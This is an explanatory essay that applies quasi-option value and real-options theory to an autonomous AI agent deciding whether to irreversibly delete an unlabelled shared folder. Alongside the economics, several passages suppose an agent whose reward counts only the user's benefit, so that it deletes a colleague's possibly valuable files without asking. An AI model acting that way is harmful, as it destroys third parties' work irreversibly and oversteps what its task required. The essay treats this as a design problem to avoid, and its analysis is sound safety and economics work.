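# Option value and the price of irreversible actions by autonomous agents

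## An agent that may destroy something it cannot restore

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be expensive or difficult enough to matter to the decision. Felling an old forest and deleting the only copy of a file are both irreversible. Since the 1970s economists have argued that the visible expense of such an action understates the loss, because the action also closes off choices that later information might have shown to be worth keeping. The value of keeping those choices open is called option value. The same problem now arises for autonomous AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and change files, accounts and messages along the way, often with nobody watching each step.

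Suppose a user asks such an agent to free space on a server that several people share. The agent finds a large folder with no label and no backup. Deleting it today is worth $100 to the user. The folder is worth $400 to a colleague with probability 0.2, and nothing otherwise. The colleague can say tomorrow which is true, but deletion will then be worth only $95 to the user, who wants the space now.

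People usually judge a gamble like this by its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The colleague's expected loss from deletion is 0.2 times $400, or $80. Deleting today therefore has an expected value of $100 minus $80, or $20, so the agent should delete the folder if its only alternative is to leave it alone forever. But it can also wait and ask. There is an 80% chance that the colleague will say the folder is junk, in which case the agent deletes it and gains $95. Otherwise she will say she needs it, and the agent leaves it alone. That plan is worth 0.8 times $95, or $76.

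| Plan | Expected gain to the user | Expected gain to the colleague | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete today | $100 | −$80 | $20 |
| Ask, then decide tomorrow | $76 | $0 | $76 |
| Delete tomorrow without asking | $95 | −$80 | $15 |
| Never delete | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The decision would be easy if any one of three features of the case were different. If a free copy were stored elsewhere, the agent could delete the folder at once, restore it tomorrow if the colleague wanted it, and collect the full $100. If the folder's value were already known, the agent could delete junk or keep a $400 folder today, with no reason to wait. If the colleague could never say whether she needed the folder, waiting would only reduce the expected gain from $20 to $15, so the whole advantage of delay comes from her answer.

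The remaining difficulty is that the person who gave the order is not the person who stands to lose. Had the user owned the folder, she would have weighed the $100 against the $80 herself, and waited. As things are, waiting costs her $24 in expectation and saves her colleague $80. An agent that served only whoever typed the command would delete today, and by that person's lights it would be right. (The last column of the table also assumes that a dollar to one of them weighs the same as a dollar to the other, which is a moral assumption and not a piece of arithmetic.)

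### Agents, principals and rewards

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses "agent" for a system built on a large language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step plans with visible effects, such as written files and sent messages. The definition excludes chatbots that only answer. A chatbot's mistake is wrong text that a reader can notice and ignore, whereas an agent's mistake, according to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), can be a change in the world that outlasts the conversation. An irreversible step early in a long task also leaves fewer corrections available at every later step.

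An older and wider usage comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. There an agent is anything that chooses actions in some environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the standard vocabulary:

- A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. For the server, that includes which files exist and who needs them.
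- An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as deleting the folder or sending the colleague a question.
- A reward is a number the agent receives for what it does, and training pushes the agent towards collecting as much of it as possible.
- A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: given this state, take that action, or take it with such a probability.

Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. Discounting accounts for this by multiplying a reward by a factor between zero and one for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.9 a year, $100 next year counts as $90 now. The fall from $100 to $95 in the folder case is instead a cost of delay, meaning what is lost by waiting, apart from the value of anything learned meanwhile. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) notes that, for a firm, this cost may come from a rival entering the market or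 from forgone income. The folder case leaves out discounting because its effect over a single day is too small to matter, though over the life of a dam it can determine the right choice.

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, or whose interests it is meant to take into account. The colleague is therefore as much a principal as the user, although she gave no order and may not know the agent exists. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the actor whose existing permissions and recovery tools determine whether an undo is possible. The two senses differ in the cases that matter most, where a person may have a great deal to lose from a deletion but no permission to reverse it.

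If the designers reward the agent only for gigabytes freed, the reward leaves out the colleague's $400 loss, and a well-trained agent will be indifferent to it. The loss is then a side effect, meaning a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish side effects from intended effects by contrasting an agent that breaks a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path with an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but the first agent could have reached its goal without breaking the vase. Deleting the folder could be either kind of act. The user asked for files to be deleted, so some deletion is necessary, but nothing on the folder shows whether deleting this one is.

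### Degrees of irreversibility

In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) assess irreversibility by asking how far someone can repair an act's consequences. They treat the broader sense in which every act is irreversible, because nobody can return to the moment before it, as true but not useful. A manufacturer who makes too much this month can make less next month at negligible loss, so that decision is effectively reversible, but one who builds too large a plant cannot get the money back. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel. When demand for steel falls, any buyer will be another steel company with the same problem. Office equipment and trucks are less extreme cases because they have plenty of other users, but even new ones resell for well below what they cost.

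Even when land can be restored, the process can take longer than anyone can wait. After loggers clear an old forest, other plant and animal communities have to come and go before the original one returns, which may take centuries. Removing a dam does not restore the valley either, because sediment has changed the ground. Fisher and Krutilla give the geysers of Yellowstone National Park as an extreme case of irreversible damage. Power stations could run on the hot water underground, but drawing it off would eventually lower the pressure until the geysers stopped, and no known technique would restart them. The decision to keep the park, by contrast, can be reversed, because a legislature can repeal the law that protects it.

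Researchers who study software agents have developed similar scales. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing, like reading a file. Some have an exact inverse. Others can only be compensated for, as when an agent cancels a ticket for a fee or sends a correction after a mistaken email. The last class has no practical remedy, such as a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup. *POLAR* (2026) turns a comparable ordering into a score between zero and one. An exact inverse keeps its full weight, a compensation loses part of its weight for whatever it fails to restore, an undo that depends on some condition counts only while the condition holds, and an action that irreversibly uses something up scores zero.

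How reversible a command is depends on the circumstances. Zhai and colleagues treat deleting a file as the harmless inverse of creating one, but it is also their example of an irreversible action when the data are unique. Waghmare and Sufi, whose own scale has five levels, list three requirements for exact restoration. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. A log showing that the agent deleted a folder at noon does not meet this requirement unless it also holds the folder's contents. Second, the actor must already be able to write the earlier state back without another person's help. Third, no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

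When several people share a system, restoring even a perfect copy can itself be an irreversible action, because it may destroy work done since the copy was made. Waghmare and Sufi ran file-recovery tests in which a second person edited the file after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original bytes but erased the second person's work. In a similar database test, removing a table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row someone had since added.

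Grading actions on such a scale also takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 software tools from the pair's own registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, he agreed with the draft grade for 75 of them and chose a more severe one for 67. A review by one person with that much machine help is weak evidence about which grades are correct, but it does show how much the grades depend on assumptions. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could reverse it.

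Economists had also found that the seriousness of a loss, and whether a replacement makes up for it, depends on whom you ask. Fisher and Krutilla point out that an overbuilt factory is a serious loss to its investor but usually a negligible one to the economy. A replanted landscape will satisfy many campers but not visitors who came for an untouched one, much as a good copy of a painting satisfies most museum visitors but is worth far less to a collector. A folder pieced together from old emails might likewise serve one colleague but be useless to another who needs the originals.

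The decision depends on the residual loss, which is the loss that remains after every available repair, refund or recovery. Suppose the colleague could rebuild a needed folder for $50 of work. Deleting today would then carry an expected loss of only $10 and have a net value of $90, compared with $76 for waiting. The two plans have equal value when the residual loss is $120. The agent should ask first if the loss would be higher than that, and otherwise delete today, even though undoing the deletion would still cost money.

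### Canyons, factories and vases

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about wilderness. For decades, analysts of American water projects had counted the electricity and irrigation a dam would supply but mentioned the landscape it would flood, if at all, as an "extra-economic" matter. In 1967 John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, argued that markets left to themselves would preserve too little wilderness. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) applied the idea to Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, where power companies wanted to build another dam on the Snake River. The paper argued that much of the conflict between development and preservation would disappear if people could reverse such changes.

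They argued that the benefits of the dam would shrink as other sources of power grew cheaper, while demand for wild places would rise. A project that looked good on this year's figures might therefore be one that people would soon want to undo but couldn't. This argument held even if nobody learned anything new. Arrow and Fisher (1974) added uncertainty in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, taking up a complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain events as certain. They and the economist Claude Henry, who published on the same problem that year, showed that the prospect of better information is itself a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher called the gain from waiting for that information quasi-option value.

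A second group of economists came to the problem through business investment, though their work overlapped with the first group's. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government that plans a canal through the Everglades, and cites both Krutilla and Henry. The government can put off the canal and still build it later, but it cannot undo the canal once built, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. The same reasoning applies to a firm that must commit money to a factory before it knows the price its product will fetch. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this reasoning into a general theory in a 1994 book. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the wilderness and investment versions were formally equivalent, but later work has found them related but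 distinct.

AI safety researchers came to irreversible harm through a different problem, which is that reward functions leave out things that matter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything a robot might break in a real room. The paper suggests penalising change to the environment in general, which led to research on side-effect penalties. Krakovna and colleagues developed the idea two years later, and one of their opening examples is an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily.

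Amodei and colleagues recognised that the penalty was a substitute for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for harms that fall on someone outside a transaction. If everyone likes a side effect, they wrote, there is no reason to prevent it. Their example of an office-cleaning robot also comes close to the folder case. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but set aside a stray phone, because the phone might belong to somebody, and its designers could check its work by asking people whether they had lost anything. But the paper treated this example as part of a different problem, how to supervise a system when people can check its work only occasionally, so the vase and the lost phone went into separate research programmes.

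This economics has begun to appear in writing about AI. *Metis AI* (2026) cites Arrow and Fisher alongside Dixit and Pindyck to explain why some digital work resists automation, and argues that ordinary expected-value optimisation will undervalue flexibility because it treats a decision as a single calculation. That criticism is fair for an agent that compares deleting now with never deleting, but it doesn't apply to expected value itself. The $76 for asking the colleague is also an expected value, and OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the same rule throughout its example of a forest that a government may clear for farmland. The rule gives a different answer there only because waiting is one of the options.

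## Quasi-option value and what it adds to a cost-benefit test

The usual cost-benefit test compares doing a project with never doing it, and a project passes if its expected gains exceed its expected losses. Deleting the unlabelled folder today would pass, because the test leaves out the option of asking the colleague first. Arrow and Fisher, and also Henry, supplied the missing part of the calculation, and the economist Michael Hanemann later restated their argument more clearly.

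Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, splits the value that a simple cost-benefit test leaves out into two parts: the gain from being able to act later, and the further gain from knowing more by then. An agent that can postpone a deletion but has nobody to ask about it gets only the first.

### The two-period model

In the first period, a decision-maker either preserves something (x₁ = 0) or alters it (x₁ = 1). If she preserves it, she faces the same choice, x₂, in the second period. If she alters it, x₂ must also equal 1. The model represents irreversibility only through this constraint. Between the periods, she learns the true value of θ, the uncertain quantity, such as what an ecosystem is worth. Her total welfare is u₁(x₁) from the first period plus u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) from the second.

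What preservation is worth today depends on how far ahead she looks. Traeger writes down three versions, in which E is the expected value over θ and max picks the better of the two second-period choices:

- Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]. The choice is now or never, so preserving today means preserving for good.
- Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. She can postpone the alteration, but expects to know no more later than she does now.
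- Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. She can postpone the alteration and will know θ before she decides.

Altering today has the same value in every version, u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)], because it leaves nothing to decide.

In the folder example, altering means deleting, and θ is whether the colleague needs the contents. Vⁿ(0), the value of never deleting, is $0. Vᵖ(0) is $15, because deleting tomorrow without asking is better than never deleting. Vˡ(0), the value of asking first, is $76. Deleting today is worth $20.

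The formulas for Vᵖ(0) and Vˡ(0) differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. Without learning, the decision-maker averages over the possibilities and then picks one action for all of them, while with learning she picks the best action for each possibility and then averages. The average of the best outcomes can never be lower than the best average outcome, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use this inequality to prove that someone who expects to learn should never develop more land in the first period than someone who does not. The proof does not assume risk aversion, so it applies even to a planner who cares only about averages.

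It does require other assumptions. Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits are proportional to the area developed, which reduces the choice to developing everything or nothing. They also assume that what the planner learns does not depend on whether she develops. In their example, a wild relative of corn grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and people learn its value through botanical research, not by ploughing up its habitat. The folder case also meets this condition, since the agent finds out whether the colleague needs the folder by asking her. When acting is the way to learn, the prospect of information can be a reason to act sooner.

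### When acting now is right

Three differences between these values give the decision rule. The now-or-never value, NPV, is Vⁿ(1) − Vⁿ(0). (In Traeger, NPV stands for net present value as usual, but is defined by this same comparison between acting today and never acting.) The simple option value, SOV, is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from being able to act later when no new information arrives. Quasi-option value, QOV, is Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the gain from being able to use new information, given that the decision-maker has postponed the act. Neither SOV nor QOV can be negative, because she can always decline to act later and ignore what she learns.

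A decision-maker who looks ahead properly compares Vˡ(0) with Vˡ(1). Since altering today has one value under all three assumptions, Vˡ(1) equals Vⁿ(1), and adding and subtracting Vᵖ(0) and Vⁿ(0) gives

Vˡ(0) − Vˡ(1) = [Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)] + [Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)] − [Vⁿ(1) − Vⁿ(0)] = QOV + SOV − NPV.

She should therefore act now only if NPV exceeds QOV plus SOV. For the folder, NPV is $20, SOV is $15 and QOV is $61. Waiting is worth $56 more than deleting it ($61 + $15 − $20).

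The $61 is the expected loss in the cases where the decision-maker would reverse the act if she could, an interpretation that Graham-Tomasi (1985) derives in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* for a two-outcome version of Arrow and Fisher's model. Here there is a 20% chance of having destroyed $400 of work for $95 of disk space, a net loss of $305, and 0.2 × $305 is $61. NPV minus SOV is $5, the cost of delay, so the rule amounts to weighing the $5 lost by waiting against the $61 gained by hearing the answer.

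With the other numbers unchanged, asking beats deleting today whenever the chance that the colleague needs the folder is above $5/$305, or about 1.6%. At a 5% chance, NPV rises to $80 and QOV falls to $15.25, so an agent that compared only QOV with NPV would delete at once. That would be a mistake, because SOV is now $75, which means most of the $80 will still be available tomorrow. The right comparison is between NPV of $80 and the sum of SOV and QOV, $90.25. At a 30% chance, NPV is −$20, so deleting today already fails the ordinary test. Option values then make no difference to today's decision, though asking would still be worthwhile.

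Waiting loses its advantage when delay is expensive enough. If a day's delay costs c dollars, asking first is worth 0.8 × (100 − c), which falls to $20, the value of deleting today, when c is 75. If delay costs more than that, the agent should delete today despite the risk to the colleague.

| Cost of a day's delay | SOV | QOV | Advantage of asking over deleting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $60 | $60 |
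| $5 | $15 | $61 | $56 |
| $20 | $0 | $64 | $44 |
| $50 | $0 | $40 | $20 |
| $75 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| $90 | $0 | $8 | −$12 |

A large QOV does not prove that waiting is better, because QOV at first rises with the cost of delay, even as waiting becomes less attractive. When delay costs less than $20, an agent that heard nothing would delete the folder tomorrow, so the colleague's answer is valuable because it can prevent a mistaken deletion. That mistake gets worse as the cost of delay rises, because the disk space it frees is worth less. When delay costs more than $20, an agent that heard nothing would keep the folder, so the answer is valuable only because it lets the agent delete the folder if it is junk, and that gain shrinks with every further dollar of delay.

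Discounting alone can produce the same reversal. In one of Traeger's examples, a project lowers welfare by 1 unit and then raises it by either 4 or 0, with equal chances. Investing now has an expected gain of 1. A planner who waits learns which outcome is coming and invests only in the good case, for an expected gain of 1.5 before discounting. She should wait if a unit of welfare next period counts for more than two thirds of a unit now, and otherwise invest at once.

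### Other quantities that go by the same name

The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced a different "option value" ten years before Arrow and Fisher. His comes from risk aversion, the willingness to pay to avoid a gamble. Suppose the colleague would pay $90 today for a guarantee that the folder stays, though her expected loss from deletion is only $80. The extra $10 is option value in Weisbrod's sense, and it would exist even if she were never going to learn whether she needed the folder. QOV is $61 even when nobody minds risk, but it is zero if she can never say whether she needs the folder.

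The older concept is also awkward to use. According to the OECD chapter, it can be positive or negative, and estimating it requires fairly detailed knowledge of people's attitudes to risk. The evidence the chapter cites suggests that leaving it out causes no major error. Economists who now write about irreversible decisions usually mean one of the later concepts.

QOV is also easy to confuse with the ordinary value of information, which is the difference between the best the agent can do with an answer and the best it can do without one. With the colleague's answer, the agent can get $76. Without it, the best plan is to delete today for $20, so the answer is worth $56. QOV is higher, at $61, because it assumes the agent waits, and so compares $76 with the $15 from an uninformed deletion tomorrow. Fisher and Hanemann therefore describe QOV as a conditional value of information, and show that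 it is never less than the unconditional value. The difference is clearest in the last row of the table, where delay costs $90. The agent will delete today whatever happens, so the chance to learn is worth nothing to it, but QOV is still $8.

Writers define QOV differently. The OECD chapter's preferred definition is the gain from waiting over the better of developing now and preserving forever, which for the folder is $56. The chapter also notes that some analyses use the whole difference between waiting and preserving forever, which is $76 and equals the sum of Traeger's QOV and SOV. Under Traeger's definitions, the $56 is the real option value, the concept that Dixit and Pindyck developed for investment. All these figures lead to the same decision if the analyst uses each with its own decision rule. The $56 is already net of the $20 that deletion today would yield, so comparing it with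 the $20 would count the $20 twice.

QOV measures how far a naive calculation goes wrong, so it is a mistake to count it as one more benefit of the thing preserved, alongside a forest's timber, wildlife and scenery. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who call QOV "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". If disk space were worth $300 instead of $95, a wrong deletion would lose only $100 on balance and QOV would fall from $61 to $20, although the folder would be worth just as much to the colleague as before. Adding the $61 to the $76 for asking first would count it twice.

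Seen this way, QOV resembles a corrective tax, and Arrow, Fisher and Krutilla sometimes presented it as one. Graham-Tomasi proposes using "quasi-option value" only for the change in total net benefits, and "quasi-option tax" for the charge per unit of development that would lead a planner who ignores learning to develop the right amount. The two can be equal when the choice is all or nothing, as with deleting a single folder. When a planner can clear part of a forest and each further hectare brings in less, the total gain from learning no longer equals the right charge on the next hectare. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some results for the all-or-nothing case need modification when development is a matter of degree. An agent that can delete any number of files from an archive also faces a choice of degree.

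### How large it is in practice

Fisher and Hanemann calculated QOV for the wild corn using partly hypothetical figures. The plant is perennial and resists several major viruses, so breeders might use it to lower the cost of growing corn. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit of this kind, and a 90% chance that developing the land would pay. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion a year from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. Even with the odds so heavily in favor of development, QOV came to $0.328 billion. A planner should develop only if the current benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas one who ignored the research would develop for any positive difference. The probabilities were assumptions, and botanists had already found the plant, so the figure mainly illustrates the method.

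Estimates from real decisions are scarce. Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002), in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, calculated how much primary forest the country's humid region should keep when the forest's nonuse benefits (its worth to people who neither visit nor exploit it) are uncertain and rising. They used stochastic dynamic programming, which finds the best decision at each stage given the best decisions at later ones. Uncertainty substantially affected the case for conservation, but both the upward trend in future benefits and other countries' payments for the benefits they receive mattered more. Without such payments, they found, further clearing might even be justified.

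Whether foreigners' benefits count, and who pays for them, affected the result more than the value of waiting for information did, which is a reason not to overestimate quasi-option value. The OECD chapter reports similar evidence from a 1996 study by Albers and colleagues, but considers the evidence too limited to generalise from.

A second line of research uses surveys. In *Willingness to Pay and the Cost of Commitment*, Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008) surveyed people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Those who could put off their decision until more information arrived would pay significantly less for the improvement than those who faced a now-or-never choice. The researchers call the difference a commitment cost, the discount people need before they will commit early. According to the OECD chapter, the sample was 158 people and the commitment cost exceeded 75% of average willingness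 to pay.

An earlier working paper on the same lake, Corrigan's (2001) *The Effect of Future Availability of Information on Willingness to Pay*, describes such a survey in more detail. Corrigan sent questionnaires to 900 households in two lakeside towns, asking how they would vote on a clean-up that would cost them a stated sum. Some questionnaires said this was the last chance to vote, while others said that if the measure failed, researchers would study the lake for one or five years and residents would then vote again. Corrigan had 357 usable responses and set aside 43 of them, from people who had apparently misunderstood the question or thought it unrealistic.

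Average willingness to pay was $1,152 among people with no second chance and $665, or 42% less, among those with one. The difference was statistically significant, but both averages were imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of $938 to $3,525 and $489 to $2,386. The results did not support the theory's prediction that greater uncertainty makes people keener to wait and so lowers what they will pay now. Telling people that the water might clear to anywhere between 2 and 12 feet, instead of between 6 and 8, had no significant effect. Corrigan suggests that people were mainly unsure how much they would enjoy a cleaner lake, an uncertainty the questionnaire could not vary.

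The Clear Lake figures show that people respond strongly to a chance to wait and learn, at least in a hypothetical vote. The drop may include SOV as well as QOV, because Corrigan's questionnaires never offered a second vote without new research. The irreversible act was spending money on a clean-up, so the value of waiting counted against the environmental project. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to change later. In other studies, that choice has been to preserve the natural site. The OECD chapter describes a survey in Sardinia by Strazzera and colleagues, in which people who heard that more could be learned about a coastal wetland were willing to pay a premium for cautious plans.

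These percentages come from a survey of lakeside households and don't apply to a server. QOV for the folder depends on how likely one colleague is to need it, what she would lose without it, and what the space will be worth tomorrow, none of which the survey measured.

### Whether a planner needs a separate price

*Metis AI* argues that expected-value optimisation undervalues flexibility. This criticism is fair for an agent that compares deleting now only with never deleting. It is also fair for an agent that can postpone but does not expect to learn anything by waiting, since that agent values deleting now at $20 and waiting at $15, and so deletes today. The criticism does not apply to an agent that expects to learn from the colleague's answer, because that agent values asking first at $76 and therefore asks.

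For that last agent, a separate price on deletion would be redundant. Freeman and colleagues make the general objection that a decision-maker who already knows how to plan in stages has no reason to calculate QOV, because she can find the best decision without it. Charging such an agent an additional $61 for deleting today would count the value of the answer twice. In the folder case, the double charge does no harm because the agent would wait anyway. But if delay cost $90, the agent would correctly plan to delete today for $20, and the charge would stop it.

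Planning in stages is not enough, though, because an agent can anticipate every fact it will learn and still treat its goal as known. Suppose the designers reward it only for the user's benefit, which is $100 if it deletes the folder today and $95 if it deletes it tomorrow. The agent may correctly predict that the colleague will object one time in five, but her objection doesn't affect its reward, so it would delete the folder either way. Measured by that reward, SOV is $95 and QOV is zero, and the agent deletes the folder today. Graham-Tomasi states the general principle that the prospect of learning will not affect a decision if the decision-maker cannot find out that it was wrong.

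Penalizing the agent for the average harm does not fix this. Suppose the designers subtract $80, the colleague's expected loss, from the reward for any deletion. The agent now expects $20 from deleting today and $15 from deleting tomorrow, so it still deletes today. The penalty correctly reflects the expected loss, but it stays at $80 whatever the answer is, so the agent still sees no gain in hearing the answer.

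Adding $61 to the charge for deleting before she answers makes the outcome slightly worse. Deleting today now scores −$41, so the agent waits. Tomorrow it deletes the folder whatever she says and collects its $15. Across the two people, that outcome is worth $5 less than deleting at once, because the user has waited and nobody has used her answer. The extra charge can make the agent wait, but the agent gains from waiting only if her reply can change what it is trying to achieve. The agent would have to drop the $80 charge when she says the folder is junk and raise it to $400 when she says she needs it.

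The case for a separate price is strongest for agents that can act on an answer once they have it but do not plan far enough ahead to seek it. Their designers then have to look ahead for them, and to arrive at $61 they need the chance that the colleague needs the folder, her loss and the value of the space tomorrow. A full planner could use the same inputs to find the $76 directly. The designers may still prefer to work out one charge for a whole class of deletions rather than have the agent solve the full problem each time. Such a charge can be quite inaccurate and still produce the right decision about the folder, since any deduction above $20 will stop a now-or-never agent from deleting today. But a fixed charge can produce the wrong decision when circumstances change. When delay costs $90, for example, the correct deduction is $8, and a charge of $61 would hold up a deletion that should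 go ahead.

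## How far benefits must exceed costs before an irreversible act

In the folder case, the colleague answers once, tomorrow, and her answer removes all doubt. A firm deciding whether to build a factory never reaches that certainty, because the price of its product keeps changing. The firm can build on any day, so it needs to know how valuable the factory must become before it should stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel solved this problem in the 1980s, and Dixit and Pindyck built on their solution in the 1994 book. With ordinary interest rates and levels of risk, the firm should wait until the factory is worth twice what it costs.

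### The investment threshold

Pindyck derives the rule with these quantities:

- V is what the project would be worth if the firm undertook it today. The firm can see today's V but not future values.
- I is the sunk cost, a fixed sum that the firm pays to get the project and cannot recover.
- σ is the volatility of V, the typical size of its random percentage changes over a year.
- r is the interest rate.
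- δ is the payout rate, the income a finished project yields each year as a fraction of V. The firm forgoes this income while it waits, so δ is the cost of delay.
- F(V) is the value of the right to invest, now or at any later time.

V follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random walk whose steps are percentages of V. Over a short time dt, V changes by αV dt + σV dz, where α is its average growth rate and dz is a random shock with mean zero, independent of earlier shocks. If nobody minds risk, the growth rate α plus the payout rate δ must equal the interest rate r, so α = r − δ.

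A right that the firm has not yet used pays no income, so its value has to grow at the rate r on average. Itô's lemma, the rule for differentiating functions of a random walk, turns this into an equation:

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ = rF

F′ is the slope of F and F″ is its curvature. The curvature term reflects the firm's freedom not to build a bad project, which means that a rise in V adds more to the value of the right than an equal fall takes away.

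Functions of the form F = aV^β solve the equation if ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0. This quadratic has one root above 1 and one below 0. The negative root would make the right to buy a worthless project infinitely valuable, so an investor uses the positive one. Two conditions then fix the constant a and the threshold V*, the value at which the firm should invest:

- Value matching: a(V*)^β = V* − I. At the threshold, the right is worth exactly what the firm gets by using it.
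- Smooth pasting: βa(V*)^(β−1) = 1. At the threshold, the value of the right and the payoff from investing have the same slope. If they met at a kink, the firm could do better by investing at some other value.

Multiplying the second condition by V* and substituting the first gives β(V* − I) = V*, and therefore

V* = β/(β − 1) × I.

Pindyck's base case sets r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%. McDonald and Siegel give 20% as the volatility of the stock market. The quadratic becomes β² − β − 2 = 0, so β is 2 and V* is 2I. A project that costs $100 and is worth $120 passes the ordinary test because building it now gains $20, but the right to build it later is worth $36, so the firm should wait until the project is worth $200.

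McDonald and Siegel reach the same threshold without smooth pasting. In their derivation, the firm picks a barrier C and invests when V first reaches it. The expected payoff today is (C − I)(V/C)^β, where the second factor is the average discount for the time V takes to reach C. A higher barrier means a bigger profit but a longer wait, and the expected payoff is again highest when C is β/(β − 1) times I. For example, if β is 2 and a project costs $100 and is worth $100 today, the best barrier is $200, and the $100 profit is worth $25 after discounting. Because the firm can wait, the opportunity to invest in a project that would only break even today is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

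Greater volatility makes the right to invest more valuable but also raises the threshold for investing, so firms in an uncertain market may be worth more but build less. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s, when prices had fallen and their future seemed more uncertain, paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. McDonald and Siegel find that a firm may do best to wait until benefits are 20% above cost, even if it expects V to fall by a quarter over the next year.

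### The same model turned round for deletion

An investor pays a fixed sum for an asset of uncertain value. An agent that deletes files gives up an asset of uncertain value for a fixed gain. McDonald and Siegel cover this exchange too, as the decision to scrap a project, and McDonald and Siegel also include it in the 1986 article that made the model well known. Let V now be what the files are worth to the people who use them, S the gain from deleting them, and G(V) the value of the right to delete. G obeys the same equation as F, but the agent needs the negative root, because the right to delete files is worth almost nothing when they are extremely valuable. Value matching becomes G(V*) = S − V*, and the slope at the threshold is −1, since each extra dollar of value in the files takes a dollar off the gain from deleting them. The solution looks the same as before:

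V* = β/(β − 1) × S.

In the base case the negative root is −1, so V* is half of S. If the disk space is worth $100, the agent should delete the files only when their value falls to $50. Deleting files worth $80 would gain $20 and so pass the ordinary test, but the right to delete them later is worth $31.25.

The table gives both thresholds when I and S are $100.

| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | Build when V rises to | Delete when V falls to |
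|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 20% | $200 | $50 |
| 4% | 4% | 30% | $276 | $36 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | $139 | $36 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | $278 | $72 |

More volatility is a reason for both the investor and the deleting agent to wait longer. A higher payout rate affects them differently. The investor loses that income by waiting and so should hurry, but the files' users collect it for as long as the agent holds off. For the agent the cost of delay is the interest on S, which is why a higher interest rate makes it right to delete sooner. (The effect of interest on investment depends on what else stays fixed. Pindyck holds the payout rate constant and gets a higher threshold. McDonald and Siegel hold the growth of V constant, so that the payout rate rises with interest, and get a lower one.)

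Some of these assumptions fit file deletion well. Nobody can undo a permanent deletion, the agent can usually put it off, and the value of the freed space is easier to know than the value of the files. Files that have become worthless also tend to stay worthless, as V does in the model once it reaches zero.

Continuous random drift is a poor model of most files' value. An agent cannot watch that value the way a firm watches a price, and it tends to learn about it all at once. In the folder case, delay costs about 5% a day, while a volatility of 20% a year moves V by only about 1% a day. McDonald and Siegel also solve a version in which the fixed sum changes over time, and with these numbers it gives a deletion threshold of about $99.89, so an agent using it would immediately delete a folder with an expected value of $80. Asking the colleague is better only because the answer will move that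 value to either $0 or $400 overnight, a jump that a model of small, steady changes leaves out.

Gradual drift is a doubtful assumption for investment as well. *Practical guide to real options in discrete time* calls models based on Brownian motion rather inaccurate and notes that processes with jumps are now widely used. McDonald and Siegel allow one kind of jump, in which V drops to zero without warning, as when a rival's invention makes a product useless. The firm then adds the yearly chance of this to its discount rate. If V otherwise has no trend, a 4% chance lowers the base threshold from $200 to $164. For deletion, the dangerous jump is upwards, as when a log that nobody has opened in years becomes the only evidence in a dispute.

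The right threshold also depends on what happens when a project's value falls to its minimum. Saphores (2002), in *Barriers and Optimal Investment*, found that the standard threshold is too high if the value stays at that minimum and too low if it bounces back.

The model has no deadline. When a right to invest expires on a known date, the threshold on that date is I, because the firm can no longer wait. McDonald and Siegel note that the thresholds before that date usually have to be approximated numerically. Likewise, if the disk will fill on Friday and the agent can delete nothing after that, the deletion threshold on Friday is the full $100.

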